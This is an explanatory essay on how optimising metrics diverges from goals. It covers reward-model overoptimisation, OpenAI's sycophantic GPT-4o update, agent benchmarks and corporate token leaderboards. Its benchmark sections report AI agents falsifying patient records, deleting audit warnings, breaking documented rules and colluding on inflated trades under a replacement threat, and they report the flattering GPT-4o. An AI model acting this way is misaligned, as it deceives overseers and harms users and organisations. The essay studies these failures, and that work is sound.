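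Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise a proxy before results on the goal get worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as the goal. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies in two ways while tracking the gold score. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

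For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original behaviour (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

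The regression formula cannot produce such a curve, because it predicts that the goal rises whenever the score does. As Gao and colleagues point out, either the errors had a different distribution or one of the other three effects was involved. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise noticeably more.

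These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and a reward model judges more consistently than a crowd of people. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later research, reports that the pattern recurs across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process, but each round brings a smaller gain. More data also has diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but either way each further improvement takes many times more data than the last.

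*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict with those that answered at once. The reasoning models did better on a fixed set of test cases, but this advantage usually reversed when researchers trained language models to maximise the reward models' scores. For an organisation choosing a metric, accuracy on past cases is therefore a poor guide to how well the metric will track the goal once it is optimised.

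### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The same kind of failure reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

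In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering matters such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

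Users pressed the buttons honestly, so nobody was gaming the signal. The case looks most like the extremal effect, in which a signal that helps in moderation becomes misleading when it is given more weight. Users may also have tended to give flattering answers a thumbs-up all along, in which case the signal was already partly invalid.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the evaluation and trial results over the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

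The regression formula helps explain why the user trial was such a weak check. Suppose a version scores 3, of which 1.5 is error. A second measure with independent errors would read about 1.5 on average and so reveal the gap, but one with the same errors would read 3 again and appear to confirm the result. The buttons and the trial both depended on whether users liked the answers, so an answer that pleased people by flattering them would do well on both. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the numbers, but their errors were of a different kind. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

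### AI agents with performance indicators

GPT-4o learned to flatter during training. An AI agent can also be given a target after training, in its instructions, much as an employee would be. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when such a target conflicts with the rules. Each of its 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare and clinical trials, gives the agent a role with stated ethical, legal or safety constraints, a task with several steps, a simulated computer system and a key performance indicator. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but the database contains only 30. It can invite the 30 and miss the quota, or falsify records to meet it.

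Every scenario has a "mandated" wording, which tells the agent to make sure it reaches the result, and an "incentivised" wording, which only indicates what a good result would be. Four language models judged each run, and the researchers counted a violation when the median judgement was that the agent had intentionally broken a constraint to get the result.

| Model | All runs | Incentivised | Mandated |
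|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 35.9% | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
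| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Nine of the twelve models broke constraints in at least a quarter of their runs, such as by inventing data or deleting audit warnings. The mandated wording usually made their behaviour worse, but several models did as badly or worse without it. When Li and colleagues later had each model judge its own runs, the models rated 247 of the 298 violations as unethical, so ignorance explains little of this behaviour. Agents checking experimental results misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a very similar application to renew a grant.

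Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios as a stress test, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. No human checked the judges' scores. The companies behind several of these models have since released newer ones, which may do better or worse. When Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors, the violation rate had fallen in five families and risen in four. It rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. More importantly, every run included a performance indicator, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the misconduct the indicator caused.

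*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) later made that comparison by having AI agents run six competing and trading firms in a simulated coffee market. When the agents only had to maximise net income, the researchers saw no misconduct, and the models under test never messaged the rival roaster. The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target higher than any model had reached without one, and told them that the board would replace them if they missed it. Under this target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other coffee at many times the market price so that both could book the revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a second copy of GPT-6 Astra each took part in the scheme in all three runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in two of three, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time.

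In total, inflated trades occurred in 8 of 12 runs with the revenue target. With a net-income target, they occurred in 6 of 12 runs, and in only 1 of 12 when the simulation marked down overpriced stock at the end. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or banned fraud stopped the inflated trades. The number of runs is small. The threat of replacement came in the same message as the target, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *AM-Bench* (2026), which adapts a theory of human workplace fraud to AI agents, treats threats to an agent's continued operation as a separate form of pressure.

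### How far organisations resemble training

The arithmetic of selecting on a metric is the same in an organisation as in a training procedure. A sales director who promotes the best of ten managers on one quarter's figures is selecting partly for luck, and should expect a weaker second quarter. Heavy-tailed errors, where they occur, also have the same effect in both settings. As in training, a metric may help an organisation for a while before it harms it, so a good first year with a new target is weak evidence about the third.

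The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted do not apply to organisations. They describe particular models and ways of optimising them, and nobody has measured anything like *d* for a sales department. People also optimise differently in three ways.

Unlike a training procedure, people can ignore a metric to serve the goal. Weave's store managers may have done this when they exceeded the finance team's cap on hours.

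People can also object, as OpenAI's testers did. That helps only if somebody with authority listens, and at OpenAI the numbers prevailed.

People try far fewer ideas than a training procedure does. A department that tests ten ideas a year has about a 1% chance of encountering a fault in the proxy that affects one idea in 1,000, while a training procedure that tries millions will almost certainly encounter it. But people do not search at random, and an employee who knows how the survey works can go straight to the fault. Organisations therefore face less risk than developers from blind search but more from gaming, which the reward-model experiments do not cover.

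One reply is that AI agents weaken all three differences. An agent can try many more approaches than an employee in the same time, and unlike a simple training procedure, it can read a description of the metric and work out how to raise it. Its general knowledge of ethics and company rules does not reliably restrain it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 97 workplace tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule appeared in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when the researchers also told the agents to keep going until they had finished and sent them back to work if they stopped early. In nearly all of those violations, the agent had already opened the passage with the rule. The approvers were away, so the agent had no one to ask, but it could have stopped and reported the problem.

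Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the difficulty to grow. In their economic model, the cost of having agents do work falls quickly, while the cost of checking it falls much less because checking takes human time. Companies then have a reason to use agents whose output satisfies the measurable proxies but not the intention behind them. This argument is theoretical, but relying on people to object does have a real weakness, because they can only object to what they have had time to look at.

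The reply is right about search and about the danger of assuming that an agent will speak up, but it overstates how alike agents are. In the persistent runs of Lee and colleagues, GLM 5.3 broke the documented rules 1.0% of the time and gpt-oss-120b broke them 89.7% of the time. Stating the rule in the request itself, rather than only in a document, cut the average violation rate from 43.6% to 8.5%. Some agents will leave a target unmet when the rules require it, as a conscientious employee would. An organisation cannot tell from an agent's general ability whether the agent will do this, so it has to test the particular model with the instructions it intends to use.

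## Token leaderboards, gaming and mistaking the metric for the goal

People may pursue a metric instead of the goal because they are rewarded for it, or because they mistake the metric for the goal, which is called surrogation. Economists have modelled the effect of rewards, and accounting researchers have run experiments on surrogation. A real case came in 2026, when several large technology companies tracked how many tokens their staff used and often ranked them by it.

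### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In the simplest version, an hour on either task is equally tiring, so the employee spends every hour on the one that pays more. If the employer offers a bonus for the measurable task, the other gets no time. The employer cannot offer a matching bonus for the other task because it cannot measure the results. It can reward both equally only by paying a fixed wage with no bonus. The model assumes that people on a fixed wage will still do a reasonable amount of work and divide it between the tasks as the employer asks.

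Suppose a support worker at the boiler company splits a 40-hour week between answering customers' messages and writing up unusual faults so that colleagues can fix them next time. The dashboard counts only the messages. Each task is worth little without the other, so let the week's value in pounds be 5 × hours on messages × hours on write-ups.

| Situation | Hours on messages | Hours on write-ups | Value to the company |
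|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | £2,000 |
| Bonus for messages, worker moves some hours | 30 | 10 | £1,500 |
| The same, and the worker stays four hours longer | 34 | 10 | £1,700 |
| Bonus for messages, worker moves every hour | 40 | 0 | £0 |

The simplest version of the model predicts the last row. A worker who takes some pride in the write-ups might move only ten hours. In the third row, the bonus gets the worker to do more work, but the company is still £300 worse off than before, not counting the cost of the bonus.

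Economists had usually explained fixed wages as protection for employees who dislike risk. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be best even for an employee who does not mind risk, provided that the unmeasured task is essential. If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, a bonus for the measured task may still be worth paying, but it should be weaker the harder the unmeasured task is to observe. The worker in the model does too much of a real task, answering messages, rather than cheating.

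### Experiments on surrogation

Surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents, can happen even when people have no financial reason to do it. In *Lost in Translation*, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler (2012) gave people managerial decisions in which maximising a measure could work against the strategy behind it. People tended to choose as if the measure were the strategy. Paying them on the measure strengthened this tendency, which might only mean that they wanted the money. But the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and also when they changed it so that maximising the measure meant giving up some pay.

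Paying people based on a measure increased surrogation, but the increase was smaller when they were paid on several measures of the same strategy instead of one. A plausible reason is that when measures disagree, people remember that none of them is the strategy. The benefit applies to the surrogation that pay added, so using several measures may not help people who surrogate without any incentive.

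Choi, Hecht and Tayler explain the effect by what psychologists call attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. This happens only when the goal is hard to judge, the measure comes easily to mind, and the person does not consciously reject the swap. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found in *Surrogation Fundamentals* that the effect can occur without a reward. Giving managers a measure was enough, even after the researchers told them that it counted the same towards their pay as other measures.

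Gaming a measure can also lead to surrogation, where people mistake the measure for the goal. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that people who distorted their decisions to earn a bonus came to believe the measure was more closely related to the result, perhaps to avoid the discomfort of acting against their beliefs. An employee who starts out gaming a token count could therefore come to defend it sincerely.

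These experiments isolate a cause, which company data rarely do, but they cannot show how strong the effect is in someone who has done the same job for ten years and sees customers every day.

### How companies came to rank staff by tokens

"Tokenmaxxing" is the practice of using as many tokens as possible, usually to look productive or keen on AI. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the earliest token leaderboard he knows of was built in 2025 by Shopify, the online-shopping company. Microsoft had one by January 2026. At Salesforce, a widget on each engineer's screen showed their spending on AI coding tools against a minimum, recently $100 a month for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent.

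Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*. The practice spread beyond technology companies. Disney had a dashboard that ranked users, one of whom had reportedly prompted the Claude model about 460,000 times in nine working days (Computing's *Tokenmaxxing*). That averages about 35 prompts a minute, day and night, so software must have been sending them.

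The best-known ranking was at Meta, where managers had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which one employee built independently. It covered more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days, the employees it covered used over 60 trillion tokens, or roughly 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average.

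Nobody outside Meta knows what this cost. Gergely estimates $900 million at list prices, which implies $15 per million tokens. At the $5 per million that Munis uses, the total would be $300 million. Gergely expects Meta gets a large discount, but that the bill could still have exceeded $100 million. The technology news site The Information revealed the ranking on 6 April 2026, and its creator took it down within two days. Meta said it had not asked for this.

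On 12 May, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon employees were running an in-house agent tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts (relayed in Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon's ranking, Kirorank, scored people's activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Amazon shut the ranking down that month, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*.

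Amazon announced that it had closed the ranking because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they suspected it was closed because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Both explanations could be true. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the ranking had been built with "good intentions" but had created extra costs (The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*).

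### From minimums to maximums

By June the same companies were limiting use. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June that Uber allowed each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. A week later Meta sent a memo to about 6,000 employees, warning that internal AI use alone would cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Meta planned to set budgets and allocations for this use from 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. In *Tokenminimizing*, Constantin (2026) also lists Walmart among the companies limiting use and reports that AT&T restricted some employees' access to a coding assistant.

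Microsoft followed in August, after finding that some employees were spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month on tokens. The median was $300, though TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* notes that this figure comes from a very small share of the workforce. In October a leaked memo from the consultancy Accenture described central funding of $29 per person a month for Claude, with anything above that charged to a project. Accenture denied that this was a firm limit. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, thinks the arrangement is more sensible than the headlines suggested.

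On 27 October, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terk Terkowitz, one of its most senior engineers. Terkowitz (2026) calls token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" metrics and warns that they could raise costs if managers used them as targets. But Terkowitz also writes that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and expects this to continue for some time. The memo advises managers to find out why people at the 10th percentile of AI use use it so little, and to check whether those at the 90th deliver correspondingly more.

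At the end of 2026, Amazon and Meta no longer have the rankings, but they still track AI use. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that Amazon has a target of 80% weekly use and has adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Meta is building a central system to track use and spending in real time.

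The main change is that many companies now set a maximum for AI use instead of encouraging a minimum. A maximum controls the bill, which is a real goal, but it is no better than a minimum as a guide to value. An Uber engineer who reaches the $1,500 limit for one tool halfway through something important must stop or switch to another tool, which has its own $1,500 limit.

### Which conduct was gaming

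The clearest examples of gaming come from employees' own accounts. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked AI questions the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long, and prototyped features only to throw them away. Salesforce engineers asked AI for projects unrelated to their jobs. An Amazon employee automated prompts unrelated to work and called maximising the throughput "the most fun I've had at work" (Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026)). They all knew this did not serve the company, so they were not mistaking the metric for the goal, which is known as surrogation.

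The multitask model describes only part of this gaming. It fits the engineer who asked AI questions instead of reading the documentation, and who used an agent for jobs that were faster by hand, because that moved effort from useful work to raising the token count. But an agent left running on a pointless task takes only a few minutes to set up, so hardly any effort moves, and the company loses money on computing instead. The model also assumes that the measured task has some value, which is true of answering messages but not of requesting software that nobody will use.

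Fear seems to have driven more of this than ambition. The Microsoft engineer wanted to avoid looking like somebody who "uses too little AI", not to top the ranking. Many at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everybody does this, the average keeps rising. If it starts at $200 a month and everybody spends 10% more than the previous month's average, it reaches $628 after a year, and nobody's relative position has changed.

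### Which conduct was surrogation

Surrogation is harder to find because it is a state of mind and the evidence is mostly public remarks. The most likely cases are among managers. The Amazon employee who automated prompts started doing so after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. If the manager looked only at the count, without asking whether low AI use had made the employee's work worse, this closely resembles what Choi, Hecht and Tayler observed. But the manager may have seen slow work that AI could have sped up, or may have been passing on pressure from above.

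Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens. Taken literally, this is surrogation, because he would be judging the engineer by spending and not by what the engineer produced. Huang also has a commercial interest in high token use, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, is a less likely case of mistaking the metric for the goal. In the spring he said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", and concluded, "Keep doing it. No limit." He was treating tokens as a means to output, though he generalised rashly from one engineer. By June he was telling staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind".

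The experiments suggest a better test than interpreting quotations, which is to see whether the behaviour continues without the reward. Choi, Hecht and Tayler could tell surrogation from greed because it did. Companies ran a similar test when they closed their rankings. If people stopped running pointless agents within days, they had been gaming the rankings, whereas managers who kept asking why somebody's count was low had probably begun to treat the count as the goal. Amazon and Meta have the data to check whether the pointless agents stopped, but have not published it.

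Some of the conduct is neither gaming nor mistaking the metric for the goal. Many of the comments under Amazon's announcement that it was closing its leaderboard asked for the ranking back, and people who compete for the title "Token Legend" may just be enjoying a game. One long-serving Meta engineer guessed that the company wanted the usage itself, because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model. If so, the metric was fairly close to the goal, although records of people generating junk would make poor training data. Meta's later complaints about the cost are some evidence against this theory.

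### Whether the token count was ever valid

Companies used token counts for at least three purposes, and the counts suited some better than others. They measure cost well because suppliers bill by the token. They were also a reasonable measure of adoption at first, since somebody who has used no tokens has not tried the tools, and somebody who has used a few million in a month almost certainly has. Jake Paul, an analyst interviewed by the human-resources association SHRM, says that "Are they using it?" is a question about adoption, while "tokens per quarter" is a performance metric.

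The token count was a doubtful measure of performance from the beginning. Suppose two engineers fix the same fault. One describes it well, and the agent finds it with 200,000 tokens. The other sends the agent to the wrong part of the program and uses 2 million. A ranking by tokens puts the second engineer far ahead, though the first made the same repair for a tenth of the price. Fewer tokens are better for a given result, so a higher count is a good sign only if it comes with more or better results, which the count does not measure.

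Amazon's claim of a correlation is the best evidence on the other side, and Amazon has thousands of engineers to compare. But the memo gives no figures, and even a strong correlation could have several explanations. The best engineers may have taken up AI first, or teams with more to build may have used more of everything. And if "outputs" includes the number of code changes, AI can raise that number without improving the software.

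Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering at Shopify, found a more limited use for the count. Thawar contacted the highest spenders to ask what they were doing. Looking for people with the highest cost per token turned out to be more revealing than looking for those with the highest total, because expensive tokens tended to come from in-depth work. A manager can use the count this way to decide whom to talk to, and then evaluate the work by talking to them.

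The token count was an invalid measure of performance even before anyone gamed it. It was a fair measure of adoption until the rankings gave people a reason to inflate it. After that it was no longer a good measure of adoption either, because someone can leave an agent running all night without having learned to use it for anything.

The weekly-use target worked better than the rankings because developers gain little by exceeding it. A dishonest developer can meet it with one prompt a week, which takes almost no effort, but can always do a bit more to climb a ranking. Because the weekly target is so easy to meet, meeting it proves little.

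### Why Amazon's assurance did not settle the matter

Amazon told employees that their token counts would not affect their performance reviews. But several told the *Financial Times* they worried that managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure to use these tools".

They had reasons to doubt the promise. The company had an official target for weekly use, so presumably someone in each chain of managers had to answer for it. If Tech Newsday's account is accurate, one employee had heard about low use in a review. Amazon may still have been telling the truth about the formal criteria. A manager who has seen an employee's number might mention it anyway, or remember it when deciding whom to put forward for promotion.

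Even an employee who mostly believed the promise had reason to inflate the count. Suppose the employee is 95% sure that the promise is true, but thinks that if it is false, a low count would mean losing a $10,000 rise. The expected loss from a low count is then $500. The employee can avoid it by spending ten minutes setting an agent to work overnight, and the company pays for the tokens. Inflating the count is therefore worth ten minutes unless the employee is almost completely certain that the promise is true.

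The finding of Black and colleagues also suggests that a sincere promise might not work even if everybody believed it. Their participants favoured a measure just because they were shown it, although they knew it had no special weight in their pay. Amazon may have realised something similar, since it also restricted who could see team-wide statistics, as Tom's Hardware reports. That removes some of the temptation to compare, but managers can still see the same data.

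The October memo partly withdrew the assurance. It says it is appropriate to use these metrics "with care and judgement" when engineers think about their careers, but Tilo points out that it does not say whether the metrics count in reviews or promotions. It also invites engineers to report where AI does not help, calling that "a finding, not a failing". Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, notes that an engineer who makes such a report may well be in the bottom tenth that managers are examining. A cautious engineer would therefore increase their token use first and report the finding later, if at all.

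### The case for usage targets

Usage targets can be defended as a way to overcome inertia. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised what Amazon's employees were doing, but told Roytburg that "humans are rigid in how they do things" and that most will not try something new without an incentive. Conaway's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (2026) cites a survey in which about 30% of developers trusted AI's output little or not at all. People who last tried a tool when it was bad have no particular reason to check whether it has improved. Conaway opposes token rankings, but accepts that they are a fairly low-stakes way to get such people to experiment and that they can identify skilled users who could teach the rest.

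Learning also wastes tokens. An engineer learning what an agent can do will give it some jobs it fails at, and the tokens used on those failures look the same on a dashboard as tokens used just for show. A company that punished all token waste would also stop engineers from learning this way.

If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, Microsoft's median of $300 for tokens pays for itself when AI raises the developer's output by 2%, or about three hours' work a month. Most of the $300 could go on failed experiments and the company might still come out ahead. But according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), the companies keenest on AI spend around $7,500 per employee a month, which would require 50% more output to break even. The Microsoft employee who spent $28,000 would have to do the work of nearly three people.

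The last defence is that a crude measure can be useful before people learn to exploit it. Shopify is the best example. Its ranking got developers to try new tools when many were still hesitant, and the company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also added automatic cut-offs for sudden jumps in spending, which caught agents that had run out of control. Amazon's explanation for closing Kirorank, that adoption was now widespread, is consistent with this argument. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton found that executives sometimes design dashboards so that the managers below them will treat the metrics as the strategy, and those managers thought this improved performance. On that view, a little surrogation is useful when the metric points in roughly the right direction.

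These arguments justify only part of what the companies did. Inertia is a reason to set a weekly-use target, which gets everybody to try AI, but not to rank people who already use it every day, as a top-250 list does. The argument from learning covers an honest experiment that fails, but hardly a prototype that its author always meant to delete. A temporary measure needs somebody to decide in advance when it will end. Meta's ranking closed because the press found it, and Amazon's closed after the press had reported the gaming. Shopify changed course earlier, although the favourable account of its ranking comes mainly from the executive who ran it. In September 2026 Shopify's chief executive was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that make more work for colleagues.

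### Evidence on cost and output

The drawbacks are easier to establish than the benefits. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. For example, she said, spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers adds up to an unplanned $4 million a month (ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026)). A senior Uber executive said that AI was not producing clear productivity gains to match its cost. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that some service failures seemed to come from careless AI-generated code, written by people more concerned with volume than quality.

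However, rankings did not cause all of this spending. Coding agents call a model many times for a single task, so bills rose whether or not anybody was competing. Willison (2026) points out that Uber must have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular these agents would become, so it is not very surprising that the money ran out in four months. A large bill also does not show that tokens were wasted. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of Meta's 60 trillion tokens went on useless work, and the engineers who described gaming to journalists are not a representative sample.

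The evidence lacks a comparison of output between teams that had a ranking and similar teams that did not. Several companies could have made one, because they introduced and removed their rankings on known dates and already track what their engineers deliver. Without that comparison, the evidence establishes that people gamed token counts at several large companies and that some of the gaming slowed their work, but not that usage targets did more harm than good overall. Whether AI raises productivity is a separate question with its own measurement problems.

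Many of the people who praised heavy use stood to profit from it. Nvidia earns money when companies process more tokens. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which sells tokens, said in May that he was "excited to see what will happen with tokenmaxxing startups". Amazon and Microsoft sell AI to other companies and invest in AI developers. Roytburg reports that the rise in the value of Anthropic, in which Amazon holds a stake, made up nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. However, Luria did not think that the big technology companies' own use made up an outsized share of the AI developers' revenue. The enthusiasm of people who stood to profit is weak evidence that heavy use is worthwhile, though their arguments could still be right.

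Some of the critics had commercial interests too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned that customers of the leading AI developers give up their data as well as their money, while promoting Microsoft's own approach. Conaway writes for DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, and the article recommends DORA's own software-delivery metrics as the alternative. Amazon's memo deserves more weight than most of these statements on the point that token counts are "disconnected from what matters". Wright (2026), in *Amazon to Employees*, compares the memo with the industry's sales pitch and observes that a company that sells AI had little commercial reason to say this publicly. Amazon's claim that the same counts track useful output deserves less weight, because Amazon had a commercial reason to make it and has not released the numbers behind it.

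## Output measures that stop working when AI makes output cheap

A company that stops counting tokens can count work instead, such as reports written, lines of code or changes to a program. Some of these counts used to be reasonable guides to effort and value, because a report might take a day to write and people rarely spent a day on one unless it seemed worth having. Once AI can draft a report in minutes, the number of reports is a much weaker guide to either.

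A count of reports may work well as a measure for years before AI makes it unreliable, whereas predicted cost was a poor measure of patients' needs from the start. The count can also lose its meaning even if nobody tries to raise it, unlike at Amazon, where employees ran pointless agents to raise a number. It tracked the goal only because each report took a lot of effort to produce, and the tool removed that effort. Managers can easily miss the change because the metric's name and definition stay the same while the figures improve.

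### Reports that take minutes to draft

Suppose an analyst at the boiler company writes reports on recurring faults. Each report takes six hours to draft and two hours to check against the repair records, so the analyst finishes five in a 40-hour week. An AI assistant then cuts drafting to 12 minutes, but checking still takes two hours.

| Reports in the week | Hours drafting | Hours checking | Checked reports | Unchecked reports |
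|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (without AI) | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 24 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

Up to 18 reports a week, a higher count means more checked reports. Above 18, every ten extra drafts take the two hours needed to check one report, so the number of checked reports falls as the count rises. This can happen even if the analyst isn't trying to inflate the count. Colleagues may have asked for 40 reports, and the drafts may read well enough that checking them all seems unnecessary.

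Even an analyst who checks all 18 reports probably doesn't produce 3.6 times as much value as before. When each report took a day, the analyst wrote about the five faults that most deserved a report, so the other 13 are presumably less important. Drafting by hand also meant reading the repair records closely. Someone who only checks the claims in a finished draft may miss a pattern that the draft leaves out.

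The report count still measures how much reading the analyst creates for other people. If a report takes 20 minutes to read, five reports take less than two hours and 40 take more than 13.

### How much value a larger count represents

METR (2026), a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, has calculated how far such comparisons can mislead. In one of its examples, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take one hour each, and half on pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review), which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer still writes four documents a day but now completes 4 pull requests instead of 0.8.

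The number of pull requests is now five times what it was, but the engineer's productivity has risen by less, and by how much depends on the question:

- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 67%.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%.
- If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by 124%.

METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two figures when people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. Asking employees how long today's work would have taken without AI therefore tends to overstate the benefit, because today's work includes things they would never have done by hand. METR's researchers call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which somebody does only because AI has made it quick. The gain in value may not lie between the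 other two figures if people misjudge where AI helps them or use it because they enjoy it.

### Lines of code, merged changes and released software

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes such counts about itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged, or added to the main program, eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged.

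The 80% figure measures the share of lines that AI wrote. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, then AI's 80% of the lines does only two thirds of the program's work. The figure also doesn't show that engineers write less code than before. If the total volume of code is eight times what it was, the fifth that engineers write is 1.6 times the old total.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer from the eightfold rise how much more research each person gets done. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, then in a standard economic model of how code and other work combine, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose. METR's 2025 data give a rough estimate of 1.83 times as long, which would reduce the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold. With that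 adjustment, total output rises by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most critical code.

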